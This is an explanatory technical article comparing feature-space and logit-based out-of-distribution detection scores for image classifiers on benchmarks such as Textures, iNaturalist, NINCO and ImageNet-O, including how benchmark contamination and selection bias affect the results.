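# Why feature-space scores and logit scores detect different kinds of out-of-distribution image

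## What do the scores measure, and what makes an image near or far?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. ImageNet-1K, the dataset used in most research on this topic, has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. A classifier trained on it has no output for "none of these", so it gives a photograph of an unlisted plant species one of the 1,000 labels, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising images that show none of the training classes, so that a person or another system can deal with them. Images that show a training class are in-distribution (ID).

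*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. That figure is worthless as a measure of confidence, but the probabilities were still useful for ranking images, because a real digit received a higher probability than a noise image in about nine out of ten comparisons.

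Most later methods keep this design. They leave the trained network unchanged, compute a single number (the score) from its internal values or its output, and compare the score with a threshold. The best score to use depends on the kind of image. On convolutional networks, long the standard architecture for images, scores computed from internal features without any class information have done best on images unlike any training class, such as pure textures, while scores computed from the class outputs have done better on images that closely resemble a known class.

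### One image on its way through the network

The layers of the trained network, or backbone, turn a photograph into a vector x, the feature. It has N entries: 2,048 in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 768 in ViT-B/16, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last layer then multiplies the feature by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b:

l = Wᵀx + b

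The result l holds one number per class, the logits. Each class i has its own column of weights wᵢ, so its logit is the weighted sum wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. The softmax function finally turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Both steps can lose information. The weights may map some directions in feature space to zero. These directions form the null space, and changes along them don't affect any logit. The softmax removes the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, if a three-class network gives one image the logits 5, 2 and 1, and another image 2, −1 and −2, both images get the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

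Three common scores come from this end of the network.

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is max pᵢ, the probability of the predicted class. Both toy images get 0.936.
- Maximum logit is max lᵢ. The toy images get 5 and 2.
- The energy score is log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ). The toy images get 5.07 and 2.07.

For all three, a low value suggests OOD. The energy score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit and always exceeds it, by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for ImageNet-1K. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score but defines energy with the opposite sign, so the score used here is the paper's negative energy. The paper also gives a real pair of images that resembles the toy pair. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 for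 a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

The logarithm of MSP exactly equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. MSP therefore measures how far the top logit stands above the others, while the energy score mostly measures how high the top logit is. Liu and colleagues argue that ID images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD images. They also argue that training raises the energy score on ID data, so the score tracks how probable an image is under the training distribution. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, and a network could shift all of an image's logits by the same amount without changing that loss. Whether the energy score is high on ID images and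 low elsewhere therefore has to be tested for each network.

### Distances in feature space

The other scores stop one step earlier, at x. For each of them a high value suggests OOD.

*Nearest-neighbour distance.* *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature to length one, z = x/‖x‖, and measures the distance from the test image's z to the k-th closest z among the training images. After the scaling, this distance depends only on the angle between the two features, not on their original lengths. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the training data. Its drawback is that it has to keep the training features in memory, and ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images.

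*Residual score.* Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, use this score as one ingredient of a combined method called virtual-logit matching. They first move the origin of feature space to the point o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, so that the constant b drops out of the logits. They then stack the features of 200,000 training images as the rows of a matrix X and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace P. Any feature splits into a part inside P and a part at right angles to it, and the score is the length of the part at right angles:

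Residual(x) = ‖x^(P⊥)‖ = √(xᵀRRᵀx)

The columns of R are the remaining eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for BiT, a convolutional network, and to 512 for ViT-B/16. If we picture the training features as lying close to the floor of a room, the residual is a new feature's height above the floor, whatever its horizontal position.

*Mahalanobis distance.* This score does depend on position. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the mean feature μ_c of every class c and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and then measures the distance to the closest mean:

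M(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

(This is the squared distance, which ranks images in the same order as the distance itself.) The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the spread of the training features. If features of the same class have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. Small deviations in directions where features of the same class hardly vary can therefore dominate the result.

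The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Σ is the average of the classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size, and not the covariance of the whole training set, which would also include the gaps between class means. Besides using this formula, the 2018 method combined several layers and first shifted each test image slightly towards its closest class. Wang and colleagues used only the final feature, because adding lower layers on BiT left the score little better than guessing. A later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the mean of all training data.

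### Where a score is read, and whether it uses the classes

Researchers usually sort these methods by where in the network they take their input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) divides them into feature-based and logit-based approaches. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) sorts 21 detectors into five that use only the classifier output, four that first alter activations or weights, ten that use features, and two hybrids. The feature-based group includes the nearest-neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance.

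Those two scores differ in something this sorting leaves out. Nobody can compute a Mahalanobis distance without the class labels of the training images, because the means μ_c and the shared covariance require them. The nearest-neighbour distance needs no labels, and neither does the residual. Wang and colleagues record the difference in their table of results, where the source of the residual is "feat" and the source of the Mahalanobis distance is "feat+label". In their discussion they call a score class-agnostic if it contains no information specific to individual classes. "Feature score" and "class-agnostic score" are thus not synonyms, and it takes a table with two dimensions to place the six scores:

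| | Class-agnostic | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **Read from features** | Residual score; nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
| **Read from logits or probabilities** | (none) | MSP; maximum logit; energy score |

The cell is empty because of how logits are computed. Each logit comes from the weights of one class, so anything computed from logits contains class information.

"Class-dependent" describes the inputs used to compute a score, not its output. MSP, maximum logit and the energy score don't identify a class, since their values would stay the same if the logits were swapped among the classes. The residual does not quite fit the top left cell because it uses W and b to set the origin, but they don't indicate which class an image resembles.

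Two explanations could account for the split between textures and look-alikes. The first is that features contain variation that never reaches the logits, so a score computed from features can respond to it. The second is that a score that ignores the individual classes may miss an image that sits in an ordinary region of feature space but fits none of the classes well. Comparing the residual with the energy score can't separate these explanations, because the two scores differ in both respects. The Mahalanobis distance is a more informative comparison because it is computed from features and also uses classes. If access to the features explains detection on textures, the Mahalanobis distance should do well there, as the residual does. It should also do better than the residual on look-alikes if class information matters for those images.

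Logits are a function of the feature x, so all six scores are functions of x, and all six fail when an OOD image produces the same feature as an ID image. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detection from a classifier's features or logits answers the wrong question. A feature-based score measures whether the feature lies far from those seen in training, and a logit-based score measures whether the network is uncertain which of its labels to assign, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. For example, if a network was trained only to separate dogs from cats, an airplane can have features that place it confidently among the dogs.

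### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD images. In this example, twenty ID images have scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200, where a higher score means more OOD-like. Detector A gives five OOD images the scores 105, 155, 185, 250 and 300.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID image. Twenty ID and five OOD images make 100 pairs. The OOD image at 105 has a more OOD-like score than ten of the ID images, the one at 155 than fifteen, the one at 185 than eighteen, and the last two than all twenty. That makes 83 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

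FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID images. Here that means accepting nineteen of the twenty ID images, which puts the threshold just above 190. Three of the five OOD images also pass, so FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better, and a score that carries no information would give about 95%.

Both numbers depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring a distance or taking the logarithm of a probability doesn't change them. For some scores, such as MSP, low values suggest OOD, and these only need a minus sign to be comparable with the rest.

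AUROC and FPR95 can rank two detectors differently. Suppose detector B gives the twenty ID images the same scores as before but gives the OOD images 5, 25, 250, 300 and 350. It scores three OOD images above every ID image and the other two below almost all of them. It ranks only 62 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its AUROC drops to 62%. Yet only two of the five OOD images now pass the threshold, so its FPR95 improves to 40%. This also happens with real detectors. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 on texture photographs improved from 59.28% to 52.79% but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%, so a claim that one score "does better on textures" needs to name its metric.

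FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Liu and colleagues and Rozumnyi and colleagues treat ID images as positive, which gives the meaning above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs about forty methods under the same conditions, treats OOD images as positive. The 95% then refers to the OOD images caught, and the false positives are ID images wrongly rejected. Detector A would score 50%, and B would score 100% because it has to flag everything to catch its lowest OOD image, so the order of the two detectors reverses. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC, by contrast, stays the same whichever class counts as positive.

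### What "near" and "far" mean

Researchers distinguish two ways a test image can differ from the training images. Under semantic shift, the image shows a new class. Under covariate shift, it shows a known class under changed conditions, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists the usual test sets for covariate shift, including ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as sketches, paintings and cartoons. By the definition used here, images with only covariate shift are ID. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies the strictest version of that rule, counting an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background.

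Under this rule, an image is either OOD or not. The distinction between near and far was added to it, and the definition has changed over time. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only semantically, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) defines the terms by resemblance, with near-OOD images visually and semantically close to the training classes and far-OOD images semantically distant from them.

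Version 1.5 separates near from far differently depending on the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues group test sets by content. Near-OOD images show specific objects, as the training images do, while far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet-1K, they judged the 1,000 classes too diverse to define clearly what is semantically near, so they labelled datasets near if existing detectors did poorly on them and far if existing detectors did well.

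These criteria can disagree, and they do in one of the benchmark's results. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP reached an AUROC of 80.27% on the near-OOD group and 77.76% on the far-OOD group, so the images that were far in content were slightly harder for it to detect. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, MSP scored higher on the far group, as expected (76.02% near and 85.23% far), but the way those groups were formed more or less guaranteed that order.

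Near images can be very hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because training had not required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

### The test images

A few datasets recur in the literature. The datasets in all but the last row of the table serve as OOD images for networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

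| Test set | What it contains | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 photographs of 47 kinds of pattern, such as striped or bubbly | Far |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | Far |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs from the Open Images collection, selected one by one by human labellers | Far |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a known class | Not included |
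| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K, semantically close to the 1,000 classes | Near |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each inspected for stray ImageNet-1K objects | Near |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 10 and in 100 classes from the same source; one set trains the network and the other supplies the OOD images | Near, in both directions |

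Papers use the name "Textures" for slightly different sets of images. Wang and colleagues removed four patterns that coincide with ImageNet classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) and kept 5,160 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from the training classes in several of the sets even after such cleaning.

iNaturalist needs a warning of its own, because two of the main sources on this topic treat it in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues describe it as a fine-grained dataset. They explain the weak results of class-agnostic scores on it by the subtle differences between classes that a detector would have to pick up, and so it serves in their argument as the case where class information is needed. In OpenOOD v1.5 the same plants belong to far-OOD, next to Textures.

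Each label is defensible. "Fine-grained" describes how little the plant species differ from one another, whereas "near" is supposed to describe how little they differ from the training classes, and a collection can have one property without the other. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* describes iNaturalist as significantly different from the object categories of ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues call it far because detectors identify it easily, so their label depends on the detectors as well as the plants.

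OpenOOD reports one far-OOD figure per method, the mean over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. This mean combines the dataset on which Wang and colleagues found class-agnostic scores strongest with one on which they found them weak. Two methods with the same mean can therefore have quite different strengths, and only results for the individual datasets can show whether the split between textures and look-alikes appears.

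## Which scores do best on textures, and which on fine-grained classes?

Wang and colleagues described this difference between feature-space and logit scores in 2022, after running eight existing detectors on a BiT model, a modified 101-layer ResNet trained only on ImageNet-1K. The residual score reached an AUROC of 97.66% on Textures, more than ten points above any score that uses logits or probabilities alone. On iNaturalist, it came last of the eight, with 76.76%.

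KL matching was the strongest of the probability-based scores. For each class, it averages the softmax outputs of the training images that the network assigns to that class. It then measures how much a test image's softmax output differs from the closest of these averages. Unlike MSP, it uses all 1,000 probabilities.

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on two more convolutional networks, RepVGG and ResNet-50d. The table gives AUROC in percent for Textures and iNaturalist (iNat.).

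| Score | BiT, Textures | BiT, iNat. | RepVGG, Textures | RepVGG, iNat. | ResNet-50d, Textures | ResNet-50d, iNat. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.80 | 87.92 | 78.58 | 87.11 | 82.75 | 88.58 |
| Maximum logit | 81.66 | 86.76 | 76.33 | 86.22 | 79.25 | 86.42 |
| Energy score | 81.09 | 84.47 | 74.53 | 83.92 | 73.93 | 80.50 |
| KL matching | 86.92 | 92.95 | 83.18 | 89.06 | 86.07 | 90.48 |
| Residual score | 97.66 | 76.76 | 93.05 | 86.09 | 94.62 | 84.63 |
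| Mahalanobis distance | 97.33 | 85.70 | 92.71 | 89.17 | 94.15 | 89.48 |

With BiT at the FPR95 threshold, the residual score wrongly accepted 11% of the texture photographs and 80% of the plants as in-distribution. KL matching accepted 51% of the textures and 33% of the plants. Anyone choosing between these two scores would need to know in advance which kind of image to expect.

The residual score beats KL matching on textures by roughly 9 to 11 points on all three networks. The iNaturalist result is less consistent. There, the residual score trails MSP by 11.2 points on BiT, 4.0 on ResNet-50d and only 1.0 on RepVGG, and on the last two networks it beats the energy score. MSP and KL matching are therefore the safer examples of scores that do well on fine-grained plants, and the contrast with textures is sharpest on BiT.

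On Textures, the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the classes unlike the residual score, is within half a point of the residual score on every network. On iNaturalist, it is ahead by 8.9 points on BiT, 3.1 on RepVGG and 4.9 on ResNet-50d. We would expect this if access to the feature is enough to detect textures and class information helps with the plants. However, the Mahalanobis distance also rescales each direction by the spread of the training features, which the residual score does not do, so class information may not be the only cause of the differences.

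Wang and colleagues also tested BiT on two other datasets. One was OpenImage-O, a set of varied photographs, on which the residual score had a lower AUROC than MSP (80.58% against 84.16%). They count this as a second case where the residual score's lack of class information hurts its performance. By FPR95, however, the residual score was better, with 67.85% of the OOD images wrongly accepted, against 73.72% for MSP.

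On ImageNet-O, the residual score reached 81.57% and MSP 57.12%, not far above chance. Every image in ImageNet-O had already fooled a ResNet-50, so the dataset in effect selects against MSP and is a poor test of how well MSP detects look-alikes in general.

### ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD test sets

Shin and Kim ran a newer and broader comparison, with 18 detectors on a standard ResNet-50. They did not test the residual score on its own, so the evidence on class-agnostic scores comes from the nearest-neighbour distance.

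Their comparison also includes GEN, which computes a form of entropy from the class probabilities and so responds when the network spreads its probability over several classes, and fDBD, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. Two other methods modify existing distances. Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) differs from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance only in that it scales every feature vector to length one before computing the class means and covariance. Relative Mahalanobis++ applies the same step to the relative Mahalanobis distance.

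The table gives AUROC in percent, with the two group means before the individual datasets.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 |
| Energy score | 75.89 | 89.47 | 72.08 | 79.70 | 90.63 | 88.70 | 89.06 |
| GEN | 76.85 | 89.77 | 72.01 | 81.70 | 92.44 | 87.60 | 89.26 |
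| KL matching | 76.63 | 87.59 | 71.38 | 81.89 | 90.78 | 84.70 | 87.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 68.56 | 90.30 | 59.47 | 77.66 | 86.70 | 97.53 | 86.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.10 | 48.51 | 62.38 | 63.33 | 89.80 | 69.16 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 76.71 | 86.17 | 71.45 | 81.97 | 86.42 | 86.65 | 85.45 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.71 | 95.13 | 66.42 | 82.99 | 94.91 | 98.34 | 92.13 |
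| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 75.75 | 85.22 | 70.12 | 81.37 | 89.79 | 81.18 | 84.69 |
| fDBD | 76.63 | 92.78 | 70.66 | 82.61 | 93.71 | 93.45 | 91.18 |

The nearest-neighbour distance is 7.5 points worse than MSP on near-OOD and 5.1 points better on far-OOD. Compared with the energy score, it is 7.3 points worse on near-OOD and only 0.8 points better on far-OOD.

Both group means hide large differences between datasets. The nearest-neighbour distance's far-OOD advantage comes entirely from Textures, where it beats the energy score by 8.8 points. It trails the energy score by 3.9 points on iNaturalist and by 2.4 on OpenImage-O. Without Textures, its far-OOD mean would be 86.7%, about the same as MSP's 86.6% and clearly below the energy score's 89.8%. For this network, the data therefore support the claim that class-agnostic scores are better on textures, but not the broader claim that they are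 better on far-OOD images.

The near-OOD loss varies just as much between datasets. The nearest-neighbour distance does 12.6 points worse than the energy score on SSB-hard, but only 2.0 points worse on NINCO.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance fails on this network

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did well on BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d, but on Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 it is the worst score in the table for both groups, and it is slightly below chance on SSB-hard. With this network, it still does better on Textures (89.80%) than any of the four scores computed from the network's output.

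Müller and Hein offer an explanation for such differences between networks. The method implicitly treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of features with mean μ and the shared covariance Σ. If this assumption holds in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the squared length of a feature should stay close to tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖², where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. Features of one class should therefore all have nearly the same length, which is easy to check.

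Müller and Hein checked this on several networks, mostly transformers. On those where the method did badly, feature lengths varied far more than the assumption allows, both within and between classes. Longer features received larger distances whether the image was ID or OOD, so an OOD image with a short feature could be mistaken for ID. Lengthening the features of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. A black or single-coloured image can also go undetected because it often produces small activations, and therefore a short feature.

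Scaling all features to length one removes this source of error. On Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, it raises the Mahalanobis distance's detection performance from 55.44% to 74.71% on near-OOD and from 74.10% to 95.13% on far-OOD. Müller and Hein diagnosed the problem in detail on other networks, but gains this large make uneven feature lengths a plausible cause here too.

### Class-agnostic distances, not all feature scores

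Relative Mahalanobis distance reaches 76.71% on near-OOD images, within 0.2 points of GEN, the best output-based score in the table. fDBD reaches 76.63%. Both methods use features, but neither has the nearest-neighbour distance's weakness on near-OOD images. That weakness therefore applies to class-agnostic distances, not to every feature-based score.

Mahalanobis++, a class-dependent feature score, fits a simple contrast between features and logits even less well. It has the highest AUROC in the table on Textures, iNaturalist and NINCO. Its one clear weakness is SSB-hard, where it trails the energy score by 5.7 points. On this network, it does better than MSP, GEN and KL matching on both textures and the fine-grained plants in iNaturalist, so the trade-off that Wang and colleagues found on BiT doesn't appear between those two datasets.

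Comparing Mahalanobis++ with its relative form shows more directly what class-agnostic information contributes. Both use the same scaled features and class means, but the relative form also subtracts the distance to the overall mean, which ignores the classes. This lowers the AUROC on Textures from 98.34% to 81.18% and raises it on SSB-hard by 3.7 points. Texture images apparently lie far from the training data as a whole, so the subtraction removes much of what set them apart. For images close to known classes, the distance to the overall mean seems to be mostly noise, although subtracting it lowers the AUROC on NINCO by 1.6 points.

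A score computed from logits can also do very well on textures if the method changes the feature first. ASH removes and rescales some of the feature's entries before the last layer computes the logits. In Shin and Kim's comparison, it reached 96.90% on Textures, against 88.70% for the energy score on the unchanged feature, and it had the highest near-OOD mean of the 18 detectors, 78.17%. The poor results of logit scores on textures therefore come largely from computing the logits on the unchanged feature.

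### Smaller images: networks trained on CIFAR-100

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested many of the same scores on a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-40-2 (WRN), both trained on CIFAR-100. The WRN is a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the usual width. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of downsized ImageNet photographs, as near-OOD, and six other datasets, including Textures, as far-OOD. The table again gives AUROC in percent.

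| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, Textures | WRN, CIFAR-10 | WRN, Tiny ImageNet | WRN, Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| Energy score | 79.2 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 77.1 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 87.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.8 | 61.2 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
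| Mahalanobis++ | 71.6 | 74.8 | 87.1 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 90.6 |

The nearest-neighbour distance again beats the energy score on Textures, by 5.3 points on ResNet-18 and 11.5 on the WideResNet. As with ResNet-50, textures stand out even among the far-OOD sets. On the other five, which show digits, house numbers and scenes, the ResNet-18 results range from a 0.1-point lead for the energy score to a 2.3-point lead for the nearest-neighbour distance.

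The near-OOD results give much weaker support. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour distance trails the energy score by 2.1 points on ResNet-18 and 2.6 on the WideResNet. On Tiny ImageNet, it leads by 0.9 and 1.9 points respectively. Each column comes from a single trained network, so differences this small might not hold after retraining. Both CIFAR-10 losses are much smaller than the 12.6-point loss on SSB-hard.

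The results for Mahalanobis++ are harder to reconcile with the idea that detecting look-alikes requires class information. On ResNet-18, it beats the energy score by 7.7 points on Textures but loses to it by 7.6 on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't use classes, loses to the energy score by less than a third as much on CIFAR-10. Using class means evidently doesn't guarantee good results on look-alikes. The means have to capture differences that matter for the images in question, and on this network they seem not to.

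Yang and colleagues also ran these scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with only about 13 training images per class for the methods that need reference data. The nearest-neighbour distance still beat the energy score on Textures (92.8% against 84.9%), but on NINCO it fell 19.3 points behind, compared with 2.0 in Shin and Kim's experiment. The small reference set probably explains much of this, because a distance to the closest known example is less reliable when most of the examples are missing. When Yang and colleagues used all the training images instead, the mean AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance over their eight test sets rose from 73.0% to 79.5%.

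They also counted ImageNet-O, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of OpenOOD v1.5, as near-OOD. On ImageNet-O, the nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 89.1% and Mahalanobis++ 95.3%, against 75.0% for the energy score. Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC of 68.0%, below the energy score's 74.9%. Adding ImageNet-O to the average raises Mahalanobis++ to 77.1%, above the energy score, which stays at 74.9%.

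## How much of the pattern comes from the choice of test images?

Much of the evidence so far comes from three test sets. Class-agnostic scores get most of their advantage from Textures, the nearest-neighbour distance has one of its largest losses on SSB-hard, and MSP does worst on ImageNet-O. All three sets have flaws that could distort the comparison.

### One theme, two families of methods

Wang and colleagues warn that a dataset with a single central topic, such as Textures, may be easy to "hack". To measure this, they subtract the mean AUROC of the nine methods they ran on BiT, including their own, from the best of the nine. They treat a larger gap as a sign that a dataset is easier to improve on. The gap is 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist, 10.52 on Textures and 14.39 on ImageNet-O.

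The measure doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow theme. On Textures, the three methods that use the residual or the Mahalanobis distance all score more than ten points above the five that rely on logits or probabilities. Any dataset that splits the two families like this produces a large gap, however varied its images are. ImageNet-O has no single theme, yet it has the largest gap of the four datasets. The gap also depends on the network. For ViT-B/16, the same calculation on Wang and colleagues' results gives only 3.07 points for Textures.

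### Known classes among the OOD images

A more serious problem is that many supposedly OOD images show a training class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets, ignoring unclear cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran their 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large transformer, using both the full sets and the images that passed this inspection. The last two columns give the lowest FPR95 any detector reached.

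| Test set | Images showing a training class | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species (animals, plants, fungi) | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

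Some of this contamination comes from whole categories, such as "hayfield" in Places, which matches the ImageNet class "hay". Other cases are accidental, such as a photograph of a table knife that also shows a plate. Removing the four overlapping patterns from Textures, as Wang and colleagues did, only lowers the share of contaminated images to 20.0%. Photographs in the "striped" category, for instance, often show zebras.

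When test images labelled out-of-distribution contain objects from the training classes, the better classifier can score worse. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a ViT recognised a roadside pole, which is a training class, and its high confidence counted as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole, and its low confidence counted as a correct rejection. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such contaminated images from four test sets. The ViT's FPR95 then improved with both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, but it improved more with the Mahalanobis distance on every set, so the contaminated images had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

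Contamination could limit the AUROC that a detector can reach on Textures. Suppose 20% of the photographs show a training class and the detector treats these like any other ID image. Each of them then gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID image only half the time. Even if the detector ranks all the other photographs perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

On BiT, the residual score reached 97.66% on this version of Textures, so it must give the contaminated photographs a more OOD-like score than a random ID image in at least 88% of comparisons, since (97.66 − 80) / 20 ≈ 0.88. The 20% contamination estimate comes from a small sample, but the residual score would exceed the ceiling for any share above 5%. Under the strict rule, flagging these photographs is a mistake, because a close-up of a zebra's stripes still shows a zebra. Part of what the residual score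 detects on Textures seems to be the unusual view rather than the absence of a known class.

The same arithmetic roughly estimates how much of the residual score's lead would remain on clean photographs. Its AUROC would be at least 97.1%, even if it ranked every contaminated image above every ID image. If contaminated images received the same output-based scores as ordinary ID images, the AUROC would be 87.3% for MSP, 88.9% for the energy score and 96.2% for KL matching. The residual score would still lead MSP and the energy score by more than 8 points, but its lead over KL matching could shrink from 10.7 points to about 1.

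This assumption favors the output-based scores, because a known object in the background often doesn't make a detector accept an image. If it did, a detector would accept more than half of the Places images at the FPR95 threshold, but the best detector on EVA02-L accepted only a quarter.

### How ImageNet-O selects against MSP

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-O to be hard (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They started from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection assembled the same way as ImageNet-1K, and removed the ImageNet-1K images. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, using the negative of the maximum softmax probability as the anomaly score, and kept the images that the network classified with high confidence. From these they chose 2,000 clear images by hand. One example is a picture of a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the training class "triceratops".

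The filter thus removed the OOD images that MSP would have detected most easily. Suppose two detectors each miss 200 of 1,000 OOD images, independently of each other. If we keep only the 200 images that the first detector misses, it misses all of the new set, while the second misses about one in five. The second detector now looks far better, although the two were equally good on the original images.

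The filter affects logit scores less directly. High confidence requires the top logit to be well above the others, so the top logit and the energy score are often high too, but confidence doesn't determine their values. The BiT results fit this, with AUROCs of 57.1% for MSP, 63.0% for maximum logit and 63.6% for the energy score. The filter did not select on the parts of the feature that don't affect the logits, so it had no direct effect on the residual score.

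The ImageNet-O images were filtered with a network other than BiT, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that they also fool networks that played no part in their selection. Detection with a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, was close to chance. On BiT, MSP accepted 96.85% of ImageNet-O at the FPR95 threshold, slightly more than the 95% a random score would accept.

ImageNet-O's images were filtered to fool MSP, not the residual score, so the residual score's lead on them shows only that it can detect images that MSP misses. The same problem affects near-OOD averages that include ImageNet-O, such as the one on which Mahalanobis++ overtook the energy score in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

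### Near-OOD images checked one by one

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked NINCO themselves. They started with candidate classes, more than half of them from Species, and used definitions and biological classifications to exclude any that might overlap with ImageNet-1K. For example, they excluded photographs of the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class named "orangutan" could include them, even though the class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They then looked at every image alongside a ViT's five most likely classes for it, and removed the image if an object from an ImageNet-1K class was even partly visible or if they were unsure.

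The table shows their results for six convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, as AUROC in percent averaged over NINCO's 64 classes. Cosine similarity, which the earlier comparisons did not include, compares the direction of an image's feature vector with that of each class mean and takes the best match.

| Network | MSP | Energy score | Nearest-neighbour distance | Cosine similarity | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
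|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| BiT | 80.1 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
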